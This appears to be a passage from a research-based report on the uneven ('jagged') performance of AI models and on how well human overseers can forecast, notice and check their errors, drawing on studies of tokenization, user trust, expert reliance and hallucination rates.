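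*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, including two model families released in 2026, on letter-level tasks. When counting the characters in English words without extended reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of words that formed a single token but only 46.2% of those split into six or more. With extended reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. Gemma 4 counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and reaches the model as the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared".

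Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length alone could explain some of this decline. To separate the effects of length and token count, Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words. The random strings averaged about 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English. Across all the tasks, results differed clearly between the two kinds of text in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This suggests that the models have trouble with letters packed together inside a token, rather than with large numbers of tokens.

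Tokens are probably only part of the explanation. *CharBench* (2025) found that when models count how often a letter occurs in a word, their accuracy depends more on the number of occurrences than on how the word is split into tokens. Larni and colleagues tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, so their error rates may not apply to the largest current systems. They recommend leaving the hardest of these tasks to ordinary software, which can count characters exactly.

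### Wording, answer order and long inputs

Small changes to a question can change a model's answer even when they would hardly affect a person's. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues in which changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice test lowered accuracy by up to 13%. Someone who knows the capital of Peru will usually pick it whether it is option A or option D. Newer models still showed this weakness to some extent in 2026, on the reworded mathematics problems in *RIDE* and the varied versions of elementary tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*.

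Models can fail on long inputs even when they handle short ones well. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy out the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time after seeing four worked examples. Most of the larger models scored at least 90% on most of the simpler tasks, which used single words or short lists. Length isn't the only difference, because the long task also requires exact counting. A patient person could do it by counting characters with a pencil, though it would be tedious.

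### Reading pictures

People learn to see and handle objects from infancy, so they easily notice which mugs are steaming. McCoy and colleagues list "lack of embodiment" among the weaknesses they expect in systems trained on text. A model that accepts pictures first turns them into numbers, and small details can get lost before any reasoning starts, so the model can then reason fluently about a scene it has misread.

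Current models can still make mistakes on the mug-counting task in *Humanity's First Exam*. An overseer who can see the same picture can easily spot a wrong count, but can't tell from the count alone whether the model misread the picture or miscounted what it had read correctly.

### Chance

Many AI systems choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured difficulty as a success rate, using up to 50 answers per question. The researchers also showed that combining several answers can remove some errors: Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024, got 52.5% of mathematics questions right with a single answer and 58.3% when they took the most common of five.

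Chance limits how well anyone can forecast errors from the questions alone. If a system had exactly a 90% chance of getting each question right, no feature of the questions could show which answers were wrong, and the best possible AUC would be 0.5.

Current models don't seem to fail entirely by chance. *Humanity's First Exam* tests four versions of each task and repeats each version, so a model must give at least eight correct answers to get a task right every time. The five best models scored about 97% on a single try. If a model with that success rate failed independently on each try, it would get at most 78% of tasks right every time. Those five models averaged 85.8%, which suggests that their failures cluster on particular tasks. An overseer could in principle learn to predict which tasks those are.

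### Difficulties that people and machines share

In a long chain of steps, one mistake by a person or a machine can spoil everything after it. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a task with ten steps will succeed about 90% of the time and one with 100 steps about 37% of the time. This may partly explain why AI agents do worse on tasks that take people longer. Sharma and Chopra describe a 2026 study in which models had to recognise a mathematical property called convexity. The models' scores fell from about 1.0, the maximum, when the formula nested two functions to about 0.2 when it nested 100.

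The calculation is consistent with people and machines failing on different long tasks. A machine may be more reliable than a person at each step of a calculation but less reliable at each step of a task that involves pictures. Either may also notice a mistake and fix it.

Ambiguity is another source of difficulty for both people and models, and may explain some of the errors that people and DeepSeek-R1 shared on the abductive puzzles. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that most models reasoned for longer on questions where people's answers varied more. This suggests that those questions are harder for models too, although longer reasoning doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

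### Do models represent what people find hard?

Models could still help overseers if they could estimate how hard people find a task, which is expensive to measure. Li, Chen and colleagues also showed each model the exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find them. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while GPT-5 reached only 0.34, although it answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-4.1. The models' estimates agreed with one another more than with the student data.

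This shows that models are poor judges of what students find hard, but a model could misjudge students and still make the same mistakes as they do. Li, Chen and colleagues compared the questions that models failed with those that students failed, and found correlations ranging from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in SAT mathematics. The figure for medicine is low partly because at least nine in ten models got about three-quarters of those questions right, which left few errors to compare.

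Li, Chen and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that models can't predict their own errors. The models' difficulty estimates separated the questions they got wrong from those they got right with an average AUC of only 0.56. But the models were estimating difficulty for students, with the correct answer in view, and weren't asked to forecast their own mistakes.

Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated question difficulty from the models' internal activity instead of asking the models. As a model processes a question, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The researchers trained "linear probes", which are weighted sums of these numbers, to predict difficulty before the model had written any of its answer. They trained and tuned the probes on 800 questions from a US school mathematics competition and tested them on 2,975 others. One set of probes predicted how hard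 each question was for students, and another predicted how often the model itself would answer it correctly.

| What the researchers predicted | Correlation using activations | Correlation using only the words in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.47 |

The models' activations therefore contain a clearer signal of what students find hard than of what the models themselves find hard. An earlier study, Lugoloobi and Russell's *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), had similar results, but it measured the two kinds of difficulty on different sets of questions. The 2026 study compares them on the same questions.

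The gap is easy to misread because simple word statistics already predict human difficulty well, so a probe for it may mostly detect that a question mentions, say, polynomials. In all five model settings tested, activations improved on word statistics more when predicting the model's own success than when predicting human difficulty. The success rates were also noisy, since for one model they came from only five answers per question. Finally, a model doesn't necessarily use a signal that a probe can find in its activations.

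On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, at every level of reasoning effort. As the effort increased, the correlation between the difficulty these probes predicted and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The models were all small and the questions were all mathematics, so the pattern may not hold for larger systems or other kinds of work.

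### A theory of jagged performance

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) examines what uneven performance means for users, rather than what causes particular errors. The model arranges all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has learned the correct answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known point on each side. The correct answers vary erratically along the line, so even very similar tasks can have very different answers.

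For a task at position x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Gans compares the line to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. In the middle of a short span, the error is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5. In a long span, it is 0.875 one metre from a pylon and 2 in the middle. A user can therefore get a good answer to one question and a much worse answer to another that seems nearly the same.

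Users also meet the long spans more often than they might expect. The average span is 5 metres, but 8-metre spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate 6 metres would be wrong to rely on the average of 5. If the known points are completely random, the average gap around a user's task is twice the average gap overall.

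Improving the system doesn't make it less jagged. Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves every error. But the worst error on a long span is still four times the worst on a short one, and users still spend 80% of their time on the long spans. If users could see the pylons, they could use the system only near them, and even a fairly weak system would be worth having.

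Users have to learn by testing where a system is reliable. Gans assumes that they test one task at a time and expect similar tasks to be about equally reliable. How fast they learn depends on how many ways the tasks can vary. The theory gives an upper limit on how unsure a user can remain after a given number of well-chosen tests. If reliability changes unevenly across tasks, halving that limit means multiplying the number of tests by about 4 when tasks vary in only one way, and by about 2,000 when they vary in ten. A clerk who uses a system to fill in one kind of form could soon learn where it fails, while someone who asks it about all kinds of things might never learn this.

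Cautious users may also stop learning too early. If they use the system only on tasks where it has already proved reliable, they won't find out if a new version improves at other tasks. Gans assumes that updates never make a system worse at anything, but if they sometimes do, users could also keep trusting it on tasks it no longer does well.

Gans's theory is a simplification, and the paper doesn't test it against real errors. Perhaps its most important assumption for overseers is that users know which tasks are similar. To a person, shifting letters by 12 places is almost the same task as shifting them by 13, but GPT-4 did much better at the common 13-place shift than at the rare 12-place one. A user who had tested only the 13-place shift would have had no reason to check the other.

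## Do people learn where a system fails by watching it work?

In Gans's theory, users find out where a system is reliable by testing it. Most overseers never run a formal test, and learn only from the answers they happen to check while working. Experiments suggest that people can learn a system's overall accuracy fairly quickly if someone tells them which answers were right. They take much longer to learn which tasks it gets wrong, and may hardly learn this if the pattern is complicated or noisy.

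### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people conclude from a single answer. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people, having seen a system answer one question, revise their belief about how it will answer another. If b(x) is the probability someone gives to the system answering question x correctly, and b(x | x′) is the probability they give after seeing its answer to a different question x′, then the change in belief is

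b(x | x′) − b(x)

In the survey, each participant read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a second question, and could revise their estimate for the first. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, which cover academic subjects, professional fields such as law, and reasoning puzzles. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

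When Vafa and colleagues picked pairs of questions at random in a pilot, seeing the answer to one usually didn't change people's forecast about the other. They therefore used their early results to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, so forecasts change more often in the full dataset than they would with random pairs.

Changes in belief were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether people would revise their estimate, using the text of both questions and whether the AI system being judged had answered the second one correctly. On 492 new pairs, BERT had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the answer was right. People therefore seem to generalise in similar ways. BERT predicted that they would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than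 after a right one (32%). In one example, as human projection would lead us to expect, a right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect people's forecast for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would.

Similar wording can mislead people too. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, solved a puzzle about who was playing where after some football players swapped positions. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

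### How a better model can do worse

These generalisations matter because people use them to decide which tasks to give a system. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of three kinds. They try Model A and correctly conclude that it can do only arithmetic. When they see Model B solve some multivariable problems, they conclude that it can do all three kinds.

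| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer, out of 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy on the questions it gets | 100% | 67% |

Model B is more capable than Model A but less accurate in use. It still gives 100 more right answers, so the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That is likely if nobody checks the single-variable answers, and this user sees no reason to check them.

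Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's beliefs matched eight real models. Their score for each question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. With α at 1, the score suits a user who relies on the model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right. With α at 99, it suits one who insists on 99%. The researchers averaged the score over many pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

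At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (0.466). At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca had the best (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

All eight models are now outdated, so their ranking is no guide to current systems. The reversal is also small, and it depends on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score's weight is on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the chance of failure people would have given those questions. That chance was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. More importantly, both figures are low, and for all eight models, people would on average have expected the model to correctly answer the questions it got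 wrong.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar reversal. In the model, a worker with limited time puts less effort into each project the more capable they think the AI is. If they overestimate the AI, they may reduce their effort faster than the AI improves, and a larger system can then lower the combined output of worker and AI.

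### Learning over many answers

People might correct these mistakes after seeing more answers. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. They gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The AI systems were chosen to be about as accurate on each topic as the people. Two-thirds of the participants then saw both real scores.

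Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Those who saw the scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Participants learned less about how the AI's ability differed between topics. They noticed some differences, since a statistical model that gave the AI a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single ability. But they expected an AI's abilities in different topics to be similar, much more than they expected this of a person, even though the real scores varied between topics in much the same way for both. For example, after the first round with a weak AI system, they lowered their estimates for all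 four topics, although they had already been underestimating it on mathematics and video games. Even in the last round, their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the system's overall average. An overseer who made the same mistake would check the system too little on its worst topic and too much on its best.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people project their own sense of difficulty onto others. When participants judged another person, their estimates best fitted the pattern Kumar and colleagues found, in which people learn how able someone is but reuse their own sense of which tasks are difficult. When they judged an AI, a statistical model that left out their views of themselves fitted slightly better. This is consistent with the shallower slope that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT. Participants still did not judge the AI accurately, even though they relied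 less on their own experience.

The AI systems in that experiment date from before most people had used a chatbot, but *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports similar problems. In its experiment, 240 people worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten items of each kind. After each item, they saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

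Before each task, participants also said how one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate. The researchers used this to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief, and how far it should therefore move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The correct step after each answer is

(f − m) / (n + t)

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the correct estimate before that answer, n is the number of past answers that the initial belief is worth, and t is the number of answers seen so far. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

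Suppose someone starts the grammar task expecting the assistant to be right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. If three of the next ten answers are right, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 50%. Someone who lowers their estimate by only half as much will still expect about 60%, which is twice the assistant's real accuracy.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because a system that does one thing well may well be more likely to do another well. But when a system's abilities are uneven, carry-over would lead people to trust it on tasks it does badly because it had just succeeded at something else.

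### Missing a pattern in plain sight

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 58 people directly what kind of mistakes a simulated assistant made. The participants were volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps with Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or stalled. They judged 40 videos with the assistant's advice and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged 40 more with its advice but without the answers.

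The assistant had three versions, each right 75% of the time. One made as many errors on flowing vessels as on stalled ones. In each of the other two, 90% of the errors were on one kind of vessel.

At the end, 72% of participants denied or doubted that they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. Their other answers suggest they were right. Of the 33 people who had used a version that made most of its errors on one kind of vessel, and who said where its errors fell, 21 thought it did equally badly on both kinds and only nine picked the right one. All 33 had already seen the assistant make ten errors, nine of them the same mistake, with the correct answer on screen.

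This failure pattern is about as simple as possible. Participants may have missed it because they were concentrating on the videos rather than on the assistant. Most people who use AI at work also concentrate on their task.

### Simple and complex failure patterns

People do better when learning the pattern is their only task. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game in which players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Players who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a button to get the right answer, but they earned nothing for that object. They could not judge the objects on their own, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

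Bansal and colleagues call the line between a system's successes and its failures its "error boundary". When a simple rule described the boundary, players improved with practice. In one case, the AI system, Marvin, failed on every small circle. The player first learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and reliably stopped trusting it on both only after about 45 rounds. Players earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", and when the objects had more features that might have mattered.

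Random errors hurt learning more. Players still learned the rule, though less easily, when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that matched it and was always right about the rest. They hardly learned at all when it failed on 85% of the matching objects and 15% of the others. Only about half of them chose the best action, and this barely improved over the game. The best strategy was the same as before, because accepting advice on the other objects still earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). But about one time in seven, accepting it cost a player 16 cents, which made the rule hard to see.

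These results overstate how well the typical player did, because the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter. Real systems also tend to be more like the noisy version of Marvin. In most studies that compare what humans and machines find difficult, for instance, the machines made more errors on hard items but also made some on easy ones.

### People who use a system for longer

Most of these experiments were short. People who use a system for months might learn what the participants couldn't, but there is little direct evidence either way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that most research on trust in language models uses set tasks or controlled settings, and that how that trust develops in everyday use is still poorly understood. Longer studies mostly measure how much people trust a system, which can change without their getting any better at predicting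 its errors.

People don't always trust an AI tool more as they use it. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 17% of students trusted the coding tool GitHub Copilot less after first using it, and 37% did after extended use. The students also agreed more strongly that they knew what it would do next time because they understood how it behaved. This may be a sign of learning, but it doesn't show that they could predict where Copilot would fail.

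People who understand a system better can still be worse at checking its output. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. Those who had watched a video about how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use than those who had learned only how to use it, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

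Other work suggests that people can come to trust a system more with experience without getting better at judging which outputs to doubt. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their growing trust could be sensible if they knew which outputs to doubt. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) is more pessimistic. Based on a three-wave survey, it suggests that respondents may have drifted towards over-relying on AI for complex technical tasks, trusting it beyond what they could verify.

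The clearest sign of learning comes from *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people played a question-answering game with the help of machine translation. Fluent and intermediate users came to understand the system's errors more accurately with practice, but those with only basic language skills struggled. Players relied most on errors that are easy to notice, such as missing content or garbled sounds, and found errors about the topic hardest to detect.

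### Why ordinary use teaches so slowly

Almost everyone in these experiments who learned much about a system was told the right answers. People rarely get this feedback at work. A manager who sends out an AI-written summary may never hear that it left out an important point. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that people don't become sceptical on their own. In one of its experiments, participants relied on the assistant 83% of the time from the first trial. In the last trials of the conditions without feedback, assistants still changed people's minds 89% of the time when people had started out unsure and 44% when they had started out confident. Reliance fell only when participants saw the correct answers.

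People can also overrate a system when they don't catch its errors. When Inkpen and colleagues stopped showing participants the correct answers, their average rating of the assistant rose from 2.45 to 3.32 out of 5, although its accuracy had not changed. Their ratings of their own performance barely changed. They had probably stopped noticing many of the assistant's mistakes.

Checking a sample of outputs helps, but an overseer may need many checks to notice a pattern. Suppose 2% of the invoices a system processes are in a foreign currency, and the system gets 20% of those wrong and 5% of the rest. An overseer who checks 100 random invoices a week will see about two foreign ones, and will probably find nothing wrong with either. After ten weeks, they will have found about four errors on foreign invoices and 49 on others, even though the system is four times as likely to get a foreign invoice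 wrong.

Overseers don't usually check at random, however. If this overseer checks only the longest invoices because they look hard, and the foreign ones are all short, they will learn nothing about the problem in ten weeks of work.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, models a similar problem mathematically. A doctor supervises a machine that recommends whether to do a biopsy, and tries to make the best choice for each patient rather than to test the machine. If the doctor overrules its advice to do a biopsy, they may never find out whether it was right. Qi and Wang describe the two obstacles as verification bias, which affects the cases where the doctor learns the truth, and a lack of exploration. As a result, the doctor can stay unsure indefinitely whether the machine is better than they are. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but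 how do we know*, an article from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, points out that someone who keeps overruling a machine may therefore not particularly distrust machines.

Finally, the system may change before the overseer has learned its weaknesses. In a related 2019 study, Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make a system more accurate and still hurt its users' performance. They measure an update's "backward compatibility" as the share of inputs the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

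Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right, and all 100 errors are on one kind of task. An overseer who has learned this checks those 100 outputs and corrects every error. The new version makes only 50 errors, but 30 of them are on tasks that the old version always got right. It still gets right 870 of the 900 outputs that the old version got right, so its backward compatibility is 97%. But an overseer who keeps checking the same 100 outputs will correct 20 errors and miss 30, whereas before the update they missed none. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train new versions to avoid new errors on inputs where users have learned to trust the system.

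## Does seeing the answer, or knowing the subject, help overseers find errors?

Overseers can check a system's output as well as forecast its failures, but seeing the answer and knowing the subject help less than one might expect. People who read a language model's explanation of its answer have done only slightly better than chance at judging whether the answer was right, and skilled professionals have adopted wrong answers that most of their colleagues avoided when working alone.

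### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence (the probability it assigned to each answer), which users normally don't see. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

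| Model and type of question | Model's accuracy | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' own confidence was therefore a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, but little of that information reached the people reading the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

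This gap could change how many errors an overseer finds in the earlier example, where a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 50 errors and the overseer has time to check 200. If the confidence scores for right answers and for wrong answers each follow a bell curve of the same width, checking the 200 lowest-scoring outputs would find about 26 errors with an AUC of 0.75 and about 15 with an AUC of 0.59. Checking 200 at random would find 10. Somebody would also have to read all 1,000 explanations first to produce the scores with an AUC of 0.59.

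Most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions. They also had to answer each question themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so overruling the model slightly lowered accuracy.

These models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence fairly evenly. In ordinary use, models are probably very unsure of fewer answers, so the gap between people and models may be smaller there.

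### Length and stated confidence

The second experiment tested which features of an explanation people reacted to. Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain their answers in nine styles, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, the short ones were typically 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the confidence statement. Another 179 people judged the explanations.

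Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so neither length nor stated confidence could help much in telling right answers from wrong ones (in the lens model's terms, both cues had almost no validity). People still gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer and when it wrote more. Longer explanations didn't make them better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be chance.

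Length therefore works rather like font size in the memory experiments. Longer text could even be a sign of error, since models both wrote more and made more errors on the Korean exam questions that people found harder. But that text was mostly the models' working, and the pattern may differ for explanations written for users.

Stated confidence is a more promising cue than length because a developer can make it reflect how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the estimates people made when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, though the model's internal confidence was generally still a better guide. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful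 but didn't know enough to replace it. Recognizing doubtful answers would still help an overseer who can pass them to a specialist.

Models can also state their confidence as a number, but the number may need correcting. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current commercial models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Suppose a model reports 85% confidence on hard tasks, where it is right 60% of the time, and 90% on easy tasks, where it is right 97% of the time. An overseer who takes these numbers literally will expect 15 errors in 100 hard outputs and find 40. But the hard outputs still have the lower score, so an overseer who checks lower-scored outputs first will still start with the ones more likely to be wrong.

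### When a system could have declined to answer

Another cue is that the system answered at all. If a colleague says "I don't know" whenever they are unsure, you can put a lot of trust in the answers they do give. Some AI systems behave a little like that colleague, while others nearly always give an answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test in which models answer factual questions and may decline. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right. In October 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*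 (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is easy to misread these figures. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra in fact gets more of the questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. What an overseer wants to know is how often an answer is wrong, given that the system chose to answer. If a is the share of questions a model gets right and r is its hallucination rate, this is

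r(1 − a) / (a + r(1 − a))

Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, answers about 5% incorrectly, and declines the rest. So about 7% of the answers it gives are wrong.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 | about 21% |

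(The accuracy of Opus 5.5 is an inference from its overall score of 48, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The same formula reproduces the scores of both Gemini models.)

On this test, about one in 25 of Argon's answers is wrong, compared with about one in five of Opus 5.5's. But Opus 5.5 also gives about 17 more right answers per 100 questions, so a user who can catch most of the wrong answers might prefer it, while one who can't check anything might prefer Argon. These questions are harder than most of what people ask, so all the models should be wrong less often in everyday use.

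Someone who has learned to trust one system's answers can't assume that another system, or even the next version, deserves the same trust. The hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, and from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. An overseer couldn't detect either increase by reading a single answer.

### How often people accept wrong answers

The 2024 *Nature* study by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the larger and more heavily trained models of the time declined to answer less often than earlier ones and gave more wrong answers that sounded sensible. To test whether people would notice the errors, the researchers showed participants recruited online a question and a model's response, and asked whether the response was correct, incorrect or an avoidance of the question. Participants could also say they were unsure. The questions came from all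 five of the study's tasks and ranged from easy to very hard.

Participants accepted roughly 10% to 40% of the wrong answers as correct, depending on the task and its difficulty. They often missed errors on hard questions, but on most tasks they accepted a larger share of errors than Zhou and colleagues considered safe even when the questions were easy. The exceptions were simple additions, and anagrams across a wide range of difficulty.

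Anagrams are an exception because they are hard to solve but easy to check. It may take someone several minutes to find the word hidden in "tac nieved", but if a model suggests "vindicate", they only have to compare the letters to see that it has one "i" too many and one "e" too few. With a long addition, by contrast, the surest way to check the answer is to do the sum again. Whether an overseer catches an error depends more on how hard the answer is to check than on how hard the task is to do, and two tasks that people fail equally often can differ greatly in how hard their answers are to check.

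These results show roughly how much the earlier estimates overstated the number of errors found. In the batch of 100 hard tasks with 8 errors, an overseer who read all 100 but accepted 10% to 40% of the errors as correct would catch only about 5 to 7.

The experiment is a limited guide to professional oversight because most participants weren't experts and had little at stake. No one seems to have repeated it with newer models. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples in which later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed on easy tasks or attempted tasks beyond their ability, but those examples don't show whether people noticed the errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones could be easier or harder to spot.

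### Experts who could have known better

Experts should be better than the public at recognising wrong answers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which popularised the phrase "jagged frontier", suggests that this ability doesn't help much if people don't use it. In its field experiment, 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

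About half of the consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but its figures would lead consultants to the wrong brand unless they also used details from the interviews.

Consultants without AI got the answer right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the introduction. The two drops from 84% average 19 percentage points, the figure mentioned earlier.

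To avoid the mistake, the consultants had to notice that GPT-4's advice was wrong, although they weren't checking a queue of outputs. Most evidently could have, since people with the same training and documents usually solved the case without help. Graders also rated the recommendations of consultants who used AI as better argued, whether or not they had picked the right brand. The quality of the argument was therefore a poor guide to accuracy here, and a manager who read only the finished recommendation might have been more impressed by the wrong one.

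The researchers picked a case where they knew the AI would mislead people, so the 19 points measure how much harm a convincing error can do, not how often such errors occur. A current model might well solve this case, but overseers would still face the same problem on tasks that current models get wrong.

Radiologists have made a different mistake by giving AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various conditions. The radiologists sometimes saw an AI system's estimates and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history made them more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

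The average combines the benefit of AI estimates close to 0% or 100% with the harm done by estimates in the middle. A radiologist who had judged a case fairly well could judge it less well after seeing that the AI was unsure.

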